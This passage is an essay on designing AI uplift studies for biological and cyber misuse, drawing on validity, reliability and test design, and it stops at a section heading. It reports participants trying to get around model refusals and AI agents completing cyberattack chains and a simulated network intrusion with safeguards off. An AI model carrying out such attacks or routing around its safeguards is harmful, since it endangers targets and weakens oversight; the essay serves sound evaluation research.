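# What educational measurement teaches about designing AI uplift studies for dangerous capabilities

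## Uplift studies and the basics of educational measurement

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes people's performance on a task. In studies of dangerous capabilities, the task stands in for some part of biological, chemical or cyber misuse, and the system is usually a large language model (LLM), the text-generating program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers divide participants into two or more groups, called arms. People in one arm can use the AI system, while people in another work under a control condition, usually the open internet without AI. Everyone attempts the task, and graders score the results. The uplift is the average score in the AI arm minus the average score in the control arm.

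Educational measurement is the discipline of designing tests for schools, universities and professions and interpreting the scores. For about a century, its practitioners have had to work out what a score shows when a pupil may use a calculator, guess, copy from a neighbour or not try. Designers of uplift studies face similar problems, usually with fewer participants and less time.

Random assignment makes the subtraction informative. Each participant has two possible scores, one with the AI system and one without it, and researchers see only one of them. If people chose their own arm, the more motivated or technical ones might pick the AI, and the gap would reflect those differences as well as the effect of the tool. With random assignment, the arms are alike on average at the start, even in respects nobody recorded, so access is the likely cause of any gap too large to put down to chance.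 In a small trial, the arms can still differ by luck, for example if the two best biologists end up in the same one.

The word "uplift" implies improvement, but access to AI sometimes makes no difference or makes people perform worse, as Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*. Organisations also define the term differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, whereas the UK's AI Safety Institute applies the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has used it for improvement from one model version to the next, with no human participants in the comparison. Two reports of "uplift" may therefore refer to different quantities.

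Developers and governments want these studies because a test of the model alone leaves out the user. A model can answer biology questions well and still be little help to a novice who does not know what to ask next or cannot spot a wrong answer. It can also produce an alarming paragraph that anyone could have found with a search engine, which is why the control condition matters. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all published safety frameworks that tie a model's release to risk thresholds. Their own uplift study at Amazon informed decisions about safeguards and deployment.

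### The studies of 2024 and the field since

Two experiments published in January 2024 set the pattern for later uplift studies. In one, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 15 three-person cells role-played attackers. The main comparison used 12 cells across four scenarios. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and two had the internet plus one of two LLMs. Each cell had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then rated the plans on a nine-point scale. The researchers combined the biological and operational ratings using their geometric mean (the square root of the product), so that a plan weak in either respect scored badly overall.

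Plans from the cells with an LLM averaged 3.30, against 3.52 for the internet-only cells. The difference of 0.22 had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if LLM access made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. No plan scored in the range the experts labelled satisfactory.

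OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 100 people working alone: 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants wrote answers to five tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours, and the graders did not know which answers came from people with GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, participants with GPT-4 scored higher on average than those without it, by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students.

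OpenAI judged neither gain statistically significant, but that judgement was open to dispute. It had compared the arms on several measures, task by task, and with many comparisons some large gaps will appear by chance. It therefore applied a correction that raises the standard of evidence for each comparison. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the accuracy gain would have been significant if it had tested total accuracy alone. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported public criticism of the correction and thought that both organisations had perhaps overstated their conclusions, since one had tested planning and the other access to information.

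That criticism seems fair. RAND's control condition consisted of four cells, and OpenAI had about 25 people in each arm of each group, which OpenAI said was enough to detect only very large effects. One of RAND's two models also refused so many detailed questions that its users fell back on search engines. A null result under those conditions is weak evidence of no effect, and RAND's result is also old, since it tested models from the summer of 2023. RAND's later paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, bases the conclusion in its title on dialogues with three models from 2024, not on a trial of this kind. Researchers have since used the randomized design in the laboratory, most prominently in the 153-person trial that Hong and colleagues published in 2026.

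The size of the field by then is hard to judge from publications. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts and, in July and August 2025, interviewed 16 who had run such studies or were running them. The interviews covered 16 distinct studies, 15 of them randomized trials with at least two arms. Six dealt with biology, and seven looked in some way at worst-case misuse. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Researchers mostly recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct invitations. Nine of the studies had been made public, and three probably never will be, for security or commercial reasons. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews reveal less about developers' in-house studies, which are closest to release decisions.

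Interviewees repeatedly said that a trial assumes the treatment stays the same and the control arm goes without it, and that both conditions are hard to maintain with AI. One cybersecurity researcher described a model that began refusing more requests after an unannounced update, while the team was still preparing its experiment. People in a control arm can open a chatbot in another tab. Researchers cannot hide from participants that they are using an AI system, so participants' expectations of it become part of the measured effect. Users also improve with practice, so a result can go out of date even if the model never changes. Another interviewee complained that readers of a developer's published summary often cannot tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned an operation.

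### What a score can show

A construct is the ability a tester wants to measure, and a score is the number the tester records. On a school test, the construct might be skill in arithmetic and the score 17 out of 20. In RAND's study, the construct was the ability to plan an attack, and the score was a panel's rating of a document. Testers can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from the score. Educational measurement is the study of that inference, which can be wrong even when the score is calculated correctly.

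Validity is how well evidence supports the step from a score to a conclusion. *Validity* (Messick, 1987) combined what testers had treated as several kinds of validity into one. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) restates the argument and stresses that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and the actions people base on them, not to the test. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* take the same position. Three American professional associations have published them jointly since 1966, and NCME's *Testing Standards* page calls them the gold standard of guidance on testing. A mathematics mark may be good evidence for placing a pupil in the next course but poor evidence for judging the teacher. Similarly, RAND's result supports a conclusion about written plans made with two models from 2023, but a conclusion about what attackers could do in a laboratory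 needs further evidence.

Under one of OpenAI's scoring rules, a participant who missed an early step earned no accuracy points for later ones, however well they had described them. OpenAI reasoned that an attempt that fails at the start fails altogether. Walsh objected that someone with a single early error would score about the same as someone who knew nothing. Both are right, but they are describing different constructs. The rule suits a score interpreted as the chance of success, but it discards information if the score is interpreted as a measure of knowledge.

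Messick names two threats to validity and holds that both are present in every assessment. The first, construct under-representation, means that the test leaves out part of the ability. A reading test containing only short stories, for example, gives little evidence of how well pupils can read a newspaper or a set of instructions. OpenAI's tasks under-represented the ability to create a biological threat because, as the company noted, they covered information and left out all physical work. Such a test overstates the danger if AI helps less with laboratory work than with information, and understates it if AI helps most with a route that the researchers did not include.

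Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the ability being tested. It can make a test too hard for some people, as when a history exam written in dense prose lowers the marks of weak readers who know the history, or too easy, as when a pupil has already read the passage in a comprehension exam. OpenAI found a possible case in its own data. Participants with GPT-4 scored higher for completeness, by 0.82 points among experts and 0.41 among students, but they also wrote longer answers. Some of the gain may come from this extra length, because language models tend to write everything down, whereas a person using a search engine may find a detail and leave it out.

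Unlike an ordinary exam, a trial with a control arm is partly protected from irrelevant influences on scores. Slow typing lowers scores about equally in both arms, so most of its effect cancels when one arm's average is subtracted from the other's. An irrelevant influence biases the uplift estimate when it affects one arm more than the other, as wordiness does.

What counts as irrelevant is open to argument. Messick gives the example of skill in explaining mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of a broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Refusals raise the same question for uplift studies. The students in OpenAI's study had the standard GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. That lost time is irrelevant difficulty if the researcher wants to know what the model could teach an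 attacker, but the safeguards are part of what the study should measure if the researcher wants to know what the public product gives an attacker.

Reliability is a narrower idea. Traub and Rowley (1991), in *Understanding Reliability*, describe the topic as the relative consistency of test scores. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, organise the subject around three theories, of which classical test theory is the simplest. It treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T, the average a person would get over endless repetitions of the test, and a random error E:

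X = T + E

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, or Var(T) / Var(X). If the scores in a class have a variance of 100 and true differences between pupils account for 80 of it, the reliability is 0.8. The other 20 is measurement error, which is why a pupil can get different scores on two equivalent papers taken a week apart. High reliability does not make an interpretation of the scores valid. For example, a spelling test can rank a class the same way every week without measuring how well the pupils write essays.

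RAND's data show how low consistency can hide an effect in an uplift study. In one scenario the cell with the first LLM beat the internet-only cell by 1.23 points, and in another it trailed by 1.20. Scores differed even more among three additional cells that all had LLM access and worked on the same scenario. Two whose members had little experience of biology or LLMs scored 2.12 and 1.25, and one whose members were highly experienced with LLMs scored 5.24. The experts did not jointly discuss that last plan, and such discussion lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team probably mattered more than its access to an LLM. The main comparison had only one cell for each combination of scenario and access, so it was unlikely to detect an effect of a few tenths of a point.

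Experimenters also distinguish internal validity, which is whether access caused the gap, from external validity, which is whether the gap would appear with other people, tasks or settings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds construct validity, sound statistics and transparency to these two, making five principles. It derives 33 guidelines from them, such as fixing the model version for the length of a trial and checking whether participants followed the rules.

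The guidelines' statistical advice fits poorly with one common use of uplift studies, which is early warning. For new causal claims, they set a significance threshold of 0.005, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05, and they favor reporting the size of an effect and its uncertainty. This is sensible protection against false discoveries. However, OpenAI wanted its experiment to serve as a tripwire, an early signal that a model needs caution and further testing, and argued that for this purpose a missed danger may be far worse than a false alarm. At a given sample size, a stricter threshold makes a real effect easier to miss. The choice of threshold therefore depends on how the result will be used, as validity does in Messick's account.

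### Where schools and uplift studies part ways

Schools mostly grade individuals, while uplift studies compare groups. An exam that decides whether a pupil graduates has to measure that pupil accurately. A group average can be accurate even when individual scores are not, because random errors partly cancel. If one person's score has a typical error of 1.5 points, the average of 25 people's scores has a typical error of 0.3 points from the same source (1.5 divided by the square root of 25). A task too noisy to grade individuals can therefore still be good enough to compare two groups. However, adding participants does not reduce an error they all share. If everyone attempts the same five tasks and those tasks happen to suit the AI system, the study will overestimate uplift even with a thousand participants.

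Schools also care mainly about typical performance, whereas misuse may depend on a few unusual people. Paskov and colleagues note that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour rather than average effects. Suppose that one person in a hundred could use an AI system to go from a score of 3 to a score of 9, and that nobody else gained anything. The average would rise by 0.06 points, which no trial of ordinary size could detect. In a study of the median size, with 55 of its 110 participants in the AI arm, there is a 58% chance that the arm would include no such person. To look for effects that an average could hide, OpenAI counted how many participants scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, but with about 25 people in each arm of each group, the counts were too small to support a conclusion.

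The incentives also differ. Pupils and their schools want high scores, so examiners have learned to look for suspiciously high marks. A developer with a model to release may prefer a low uplift result, which it will get if participants barely try or if no one can do the task.

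## What is measured: the person, the tool or the two together

Schools and uplift studies also differ over whose performance a score should describe. A mathematics exam that bans calculators measures what a pupil can do alone. An exam that allows them measures what the pupil can do with a calculator, which is a different construct and may rank the class differently. Nobody used to ask how the calculator would score by itself, but the question makes sense for AI models, which can now complete many of the tests that people take. An uplift study therefore has to distinguish three constructs: what a person can do unaided (here, without AI but usually with a search engine), what the same person can do with the tool, and what the tool can do alone.

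### Effects with a technology and effects of it

In *Partners in Cognition* (1991), the educational psychologists Salomon, Perkins and Globerson separated effects *with* a technology from effects *of* it. An effect with a technology is the change in performance while the person is using it. An effect of a technology is what stays with the person afterwards, which they called a cognitive residue. Someone who types with a spell-checker leaves fewer mistakes, which is an effect with it. Any change in how well that person spells by hand the next day is an effect of it. Salomon and his co-authors did not expect access alone to produce either effect, since both depend on how thoughtfully the person engages with the tool.

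Perkins took the idea further in *Person-Plus* (1993), which contrasted the "person-solo", who has no outside resources, with the "person-plus", who can draw on notes, books, instruments and other people. On this view, a student's notebook holds part of what the student has learned, provided the student can find the right page and understand it. Perkins cared much more about whether people can access knowledge when they need it than about whether it is in their heads or on paper. He objected that schools let students use such resources while studying but then examine them as person-solo.

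Two recent sets of experiments show how much the two effects can differ with AI. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a randomized trial at the consultancy BCG. The trial involved 986 consultants, most of whom reported no coding experience, and 487 of them submitted work. The AI arm got ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training in using it. The control arm got equivalent training in Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources. Each consultant then received two of three 90-minute data science tasks, which the researchers had designed so that ChatGPT could not solve them alone.

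The consultants with ChatGPT outscored the control arm by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Those who started with some coding skill did as well as professional data scientists on coding and statistics. Afterwards everyone answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the ChatGPT arm did better. They compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which helps people lift more only while they wear it. Even after a few hours of using ChatGPT, the consultants in that arm were worse than the control arm at guessing which problems it could solve.

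The consultants may still have learned something. The control arm had spent the same hours practising with other resources, so the comparison shows only that ChatGPT left the consultants with no detectable advantage over that practice.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports a stronger result from a series of randomized trials with 1,222 participants. AI improved short-term performance on tasks such as mathematical reasoning, but people who had used it then did significantly worse without it than those who had not, and were more likely to give up. One experiment repeated the test with reading passages from the SAT, an American university admissions exam. According to The Decoder, the control group had a sidebar of general test tips during practice, so both groups went through a change when the test began. The researchers counted any answer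 given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody can read the passage that fast. The former AI users again solved fewer questions and skipped more.

Liu suggests that AI teaches people to expect immediate answers. That is consistent with the skipping, but a drop measured right after people lose the tool may also be a temporary disruption. Distinguishing that from a lost habit would require a test weeks later.

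For misuse, the construct that normally matters is the person with the tool. Schools test pupils alone because a certificate is a statement about the pupil, but someone planning an attack with a chatbot will presumably keep using it. A plan that works is just as dangerous if the attacker could not have explained it. In a case like the BCG one, a trial that took the AI away before the final test would show little uplift and badly understate the threat.

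The lasting effect matters when access can end. A developer can close a suspicious account, tighten a model's safeguards or withdraw the model altogether. These measures remove the effect with the model, but users keep whatever they have already learned. The distinction matters less for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are free to download, because a developer cannot recall them. It matters more for laboratory work, where a person may have to notice that something is going wrong before thinking to ask about it.

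As with Perkins's notebook, a user who loses access to AI still has the saved conversations, the downloaded papers and the half-written plan. A follow-up test of lasting uplift should therefore let participants keep their notes. Otherwise it will measure the person-solo, when the threat is a person who still has those materials. Liu's findings raise the possibility that people cut off from AI would instead do worse than if they had never had it. Relying on that would be rash, since an attacker has more reason to persist than someone answering reading questions in a study.

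### A design with three conditions

Most uplift trials have compared an AI arm with a control arm and attributed the difference to the tool. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue for at least three conditions. In the first, people or teams work without AI but with their usual search engines and documentation. In the second, the AI system does the same tasks alone. In the third, people work with the AI through the interface they would use in practice.

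Comparing people with AI to people without it gives the uplift. Comparing people with AI to the AI alone shows what the people contribute. Vaccaro and colleagues express this as a synergy ratio:

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

Here HAI is the score of people with AI, H is the score of people without it, AI is the score of the system alone, and max(H, AI) is the larger of the last two. The ratio is above 1 when people with AI score higher than both people alone and the system alone, and below 1 when either of those scores higher than the combination.

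Suppose people score 20 without AI and 45 with it, an uplift of 25 points. If the model alone scores 30, the synergy ratio is 45/30, or 1.5, and people are adding something the model lacks. If the model alone scores 60, the ratio is 0.75, and people are getting worse results with the model than it gets alone. A trial that only compared people with and without AI would show the same uplift in both cases. The second case is more worrying for a safety decision, because users could do considerably more damage just by learning to use the model they already have.

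The AI-only condition also helps researchers identify the cause of a high score in the AI arm. The person and the model may have worked together productively, or the person may have only pasted in the question and copied out the answer. Researchers need to know which in order to predict the uplift from the next model. If people only relay answers, a better model should raise their scores almost directly, but if success depends on their judgement, their skill, training and time will affect how much of the improvement they can use.

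Even in an AI-only condition, a person writes the prompt, chooses which software tools the model may use and decides whether to restart a stalled run. If that person is an expert, their expertise can affect the score through the wording of the prompt. A score meant to show what a novice could get by handing the task to the model should therefore come from prompts that a novice could write.

None of the three conditions measures the effect of the technology. That requires a further stage in which people from both human arms work without AI, like the final questions in the BCG trial. This stage would probably be worth the extra hour in a study concerned with account bans or model withdrawals.

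### A simple model of a person with a tool

Testing specialists use item response theory to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of a task. In its simplest version, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, a person's chance of success depends only on the gap between the two. An extra term for AI gives:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ + zg − b

The symbol p is the probability that a particular person succeeds on a particular task. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and ln is the natural logarithm, so the left-hand side is the log-odds of success. It is zero when success and failure are equally likely, positive when success is more likely and negative when failure is. The person's ability without AI is θ (theta), and the difficulty of the task is b. The variable z is 1 if the person has AI and 0 otherwise, and g is the gain this person gets from it. θ, g and b are all on the log-odds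 scale.

A novice with an ability of −1 facing a task of difficulty 2 has log-odds of success of −3, or a chance of about 5%. If AI adds 1.5 to the log-odds, the chance rises to about 18%. Someone with an ability of 2 has an even chance at the same task, and the same gain raises it to about 82%. The gain adds 13 percentage points for the novice and 32 for the more able person, so comparing percentage-point uplifts between novices and experts can mislead about who benefits more from the tool.

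If each participant works in only one arm, the researcher can estimate the average gain from AI but not any individual's. A high scorer in the AI arm might have high ability (high θ) or be good at using AI (high g), and the researcher can't tell which without having participants work both with and without AI, or giving everyone a test without AI at the start. The distinction matters if some people are unusually good at using AI, since they may be the most important people to identify in a misuse study.

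*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar model in an appendix. It starts from an average for each test and arm, then adds a personal starting level for each participant, a personal shift when AI is available and an adjustment for the question. Zhang's team used the model to analyse features of participants' written comments, such as length and expressed confidence, and did not use it to split accuracy into solo ability and gain from AI. They also allowed for dropping the personal shift if the calculation did not converge, a realistic precaution because estimating a separate gain for each person takes many answers per person in both conditions.

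The equation treats AI as a boost to the person, g, that is the same size on every task. But tasks that are hard for people may be easy for a model, and the reverse, so g ought to vary with the task. When the model can produce the whole answer, the result may depend very little on the person's own ability, so the equation describes someone working with an assistant better than someone passing on a finished answer. These weaknesses matter more as models improve.

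### Novices, experts and models on the same questions

The study by Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, comes closest to the three-condition design, and adds experts. It tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of tasks, all done on a computer. Six were question sets about biology, laboratory practice and troubleshooting, including the Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and the other two were longer problems that required programming. Participants had between 1.5 and 13 hours, depending on the task. Those in the AI arm could use several models together, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

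The 57 participants were split between two experiments. In one, ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered the six question sets over two months. They had AI for every other task, in a fixed order rather than at random. The other 47 had a science or engineering background and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them a condition and, usually, a single task.

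Averaged across all eight sets and adjusted for variation, accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, an odds ratio of 4.16. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they scored 10.4% and 41.3%. In the response model, these are gains of roughly 2.0 and 1.8 in log-odds. The largest gain was on one of the coding tasks, from 16.7% to 77.8%. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology problem for which the researchers gave both arms the key paper.

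Experts without AI had answered four of the question sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three. The novices scored 27.7% against the experts' 22.2% on the virology test and 41.3% against 31.0% on the human pathogen test. The experts scored higher on a molecular biology test, by 32.5% to 25.3%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had up to 90. "Novices with AI outperform experts" therefore fairly describes the scores, but the experts might have done better with as much time as the novices.

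The models alone often scored highest. On the molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3% and the best model by itself scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the figures were 42.2% and 60.5%. The models received only the questions, with no worked examples, while the novices could consult several models for an hour and a half.

Part of that gap arises because the "best model" was picked from several after the scores were in, and novices had no way of knowing in advance which it would be. On the human pathogen test, the average model scored 41.1%, almost exactly the same as the novices with AI. But choosing the wrong model can't be the whole explanation, because people also had to decide what to do with the answers.

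Zhang and colleagues had an LLM search the participants' comments for descriptions of how they had worked. Among those with AI, 83% described checking a model's output at least once, and 52% expressed doubt about which of several models to believe. One participant wrote that two models contradicted each other about a laboratory step, so they had to look elsewhere for the answer. Teachers would approve of this checking, but a novice who overrules a model needs to know when it is wrong, and on their own, these novices scored only around 5 or 10% on the questions. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This is only a correlation, and people may defer most when a model is plainly right, but it fits the idea that novices lost marks by trusting the models too little.

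Novices with AI scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects, while the best model alone scored 21.1% and the average model 10.7%. The researchers took this as a sign that going back and forth with a model helps on more open-ended questions, although some participants had found questions from this set posted online.

The results are strong evidence that AI improved these ten people's answers to biology questions, but weaker evidence about novices in general. The results for six of the eight sets come from the same ten people, and collecting more answers from them cannot make up for the small sample. Some of the 57 participants also had experience of testing language models.

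The alternating design has a second drawback, which Salomon, Perkins and Globerson's distinction helps to explain. When someone works with AI on Monday and without it on Tuesday, any effect *of* the AI carries over into the control condition. If the person learned some biology on Monday, Tuesday's score rises and the study underestimates uplift. If the person has become quicker to give up, as in Liu's trials, Tuesday's score falls and the study overestimates uplift. Random order would spread these effects more evenly, but only separate groups would remove them, and separate groups don't show how much each person gained. Carry-over alone could produce a small gap, but is unlikely to produce one as large as the gap on the virology test.

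### RAND's cyber trial and the agents that followed

Cybersecurity offers a clearer example of how the three constructs differ, because the whole task can take place on a computer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to test whether AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The trial had 157 participants of more than one skill level, about half with AI and half without. They attempted three attack chains, which are sequences of steps that make up a complete attack on a practice system. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

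The trial's estimates of uplift for completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant at any skill level, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but this was also not statistically significant.

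Aguirre and colleagues read the larger gains for novices as a possible sign of "skill-levelling", in which AI helps weaker performers most. This reading calls for some caution because, under the response model, an equal gain in log-odds could add fewer percentage points for technical participants if they already completed the easiest chain fairly often without AI. The speed figures have a different problem, since they cover only people who finished. AI may have helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have been left out of the comparison, which would make the AI arm look slower than it was.

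The trial's most useful finding is that AI helped novices most on the first questions in the chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift: AI gave people some mixture of basic skill and motivation to carry on, more than it improved their execution at every step. A test of the model alone could not have shown this, because it would not measure people's motivation. It also could not have shown how much time people lost to safeguards. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

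RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents, programs in which a language model can run commands and act on the results. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the earlier trial had eight hours and, even with chatbots, almost never solved the harder challenges. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and otherwise only helped occasionally, when a process hung.

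A trial that ended in January found little significant uplift, and by April a publicly available tool could do everything the trial had tested. The two results are compatible because they measure different constructs with different models, and the first was correct about people using the chatbots of 2025. But anyone who took it as evidence that AI posed little cyber risk would have been wrong within months.

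The follow-up leaves open why the results changed so much. The agents ran newer models and could also act on a system directly, whereas a chatbot can only advise a person, who must then type the commands. If RAND had also tested the 2025 models as agents, it could have separated these two explanations. If those models had solved the chains alone, the low uplift would have been a warning that the trial's participants were limiting a capable system. If the models had failed, the low uplift would have reflected the limits of the models at the time. An AI-only condition in the original trial would have added very little to the expense of having 157 participants work for up to eight hours each.

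Sperisen and colleagues conclude that these attacks are now open to anyone who can install Claude Code. That is a reasonable inference, but they tested the agent with RAND researchers operating it. The follow-up had no new human arm, so it did not measure the person and the tool together, including whether novices would choose the right tool, install it and phrase the request without triggering a refusal. The researchers note that installation may still daunt non-technical users, though a chatbot can talk them through it.

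They also saw one model use progress that an earlier model had left on the target system, which saved it time and money. An exam candidate would have a similar advantage if the previous candidate had left some working on the desk. Real attackers might benefit in this way from badly repaired systems, but a comparison between models needs a clean copy of the task for each run.

### When an agent can finish the task alone

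By December 2026, agents were finishing far harder tests. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range (a simulated company network for practising attacks). In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier range, which represented a small and weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

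GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The main qualifications, according to the Thesis9 article, are that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

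The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which shows that it is consistent on this network. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%, because a model that failed that often would have a 5% chance of completing 12 runs without a failure. The bigger limit is that all the runs used the same network. In testing terms, the model answered one very long question correctly 12 times, which is good evidence that it is reliable on that question but much weaker evidence about its reliability on other networks.

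If an agent can do the whole task, it is fair to ask what a human trial would add. People can't improve on a perfect score. The AI arm would then measure how often its members let the agent get on with it. A simple formula shows what this does to the results:

s = da + (1 − d)h

Here s is the success rate in the AI arm, and d is the share of attempts in which people hand the whole task to the agent and accept the result. The agent's success rate by itself is a, and h is the success rate when people use AI in some other way, such as asking for advice and doing the work themselves. Suppose a is 90% and h is 20%. If people hand over the task in a quarter of attempts, s is 37.5%. If they do so in three-quarters of attempts, s is 72.5%, so the uplift is 35 percentage points higher with the same model.

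Human trials of such tasks can therefore understate what a well-informed attacker could do, since that person can always hand the task to the AI. For a purely digital task, a decision-maker worried about capable attackers should use the higher of the AI-only score and the score of people with AI. The two scores need to come from comparable conditions, though, and the Zero Energy runs were done without the safeguards that users of the public version would have to get past.

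A human trial can still measure what d and h stand for. It can show whether novices think of using an agent, how many give up after a refusal, and whether they can tell a finished job from one the agent only claims to have finished. These facts are useful for designing safeguards, but they are a poor basis for declaring a model safe, because a change in the product, such as a simpler installer, could quickly alter them.

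Some digital tasks also remain beyond the models. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. The model solved none of the Elite challenges, the top category. People could still add something on tasks like these, and the people to study are probably experts. Researchers would learn little from a trial with novices if neither the novices nor the model could get started, whereas a skilled attacker might supply the one step the model keeps missing.

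Defenders of human trials also reply, more broadly, that people still choose the goals, obtain the materials and do the physical work. Choosing goals matters a great deal for who is to blame, but it takes little skill, so an uplift study would have little to measure. Obtaining materials is a better example because it can involve spending money, dealing with suppliers and avoiding suspicion. An AI agent can draft emails to suppliers, but a person may still have to receive the delivery.

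The argument about physical work is the strongest part of the reply, and it applies much more to biology than to hacking. Every task in Zhang and colleagues' study took place on a computer, and they describe the step from there to the laboratory as an urgent open question. Even a model that correctly answers more questions about laboratory practice than an expert cannot carry out the procedure. Unless the laboratory is fully automated, researchers cannot test the AI alone, so they can learn what it adds at the bench only by watching people try to use it there.

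## Tasks and participants that stand in for the real threat

Researchers running an uplift study of dangerous capabilities cannot ask participants to make a weapon at the bench. They assign a harmless laboratory procedure as a proxy task, and they recruit volunteers, such as students or office staff, in place of the people who might misuse the model. The results are informative about the threat only if both the task and the volunteers resemble what they replace.

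### From a claim to a task

Evidence-centred design is a method for choosing test tasks. *On the Structure of Educational Assessments* (Mislevy, Steinberg and Almond, 2003) describes assessment as watching what students say, do or make in a few situations and inferring what they can do more generally. Before writing any questions, the designer states the claim that the test should support, decides what behaviour would be good evidence for it, and then looks for a task that draws out that behaviour.

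Mislevy and Riconscente (2005), in *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*, compare the reasoning to a court case. If a witness saw the defendant driving a red car shortly after a red car was stolen, the testimony is relevant, but a friend may have lent the defendant a different red car. The evidence needs a warrant, their term for a general reason that connects it to the claim, and it is only as strong as the court's grounds for dismissing other explanations.

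Suppose a developer wants to test the claim that a model would enable people without laboratory training to carry out a difficult biological procedure that they could not manage with the internet alone. This claim specifies the people, the achievement and the comparison. Good evidence would be that untrained people complete such a procedure on their own, including noticing and fixing problems, more often with the model than without it. A good written description of the procedure would be weaker evidence, because someone can copy a description without being able to follow it. The task should therefore be a harmless procedure of similar difficulty in a real laboratory. Participants should be told the goal but left to find the method.

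The warrant here is that the harmless procedure and the dangerous one require the same skills. Experts can check this for each step, and may find that it holds for only some of them. Listing other explanations for the results in advance also improves the design. If participants with AI succeed, a supervisor may have given them a hint, or the kit may have been so complete that nobody had to choose materials. If they fail, they may have needed another week, which an attacker would have had.

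### Describing a procedure and carrying it out

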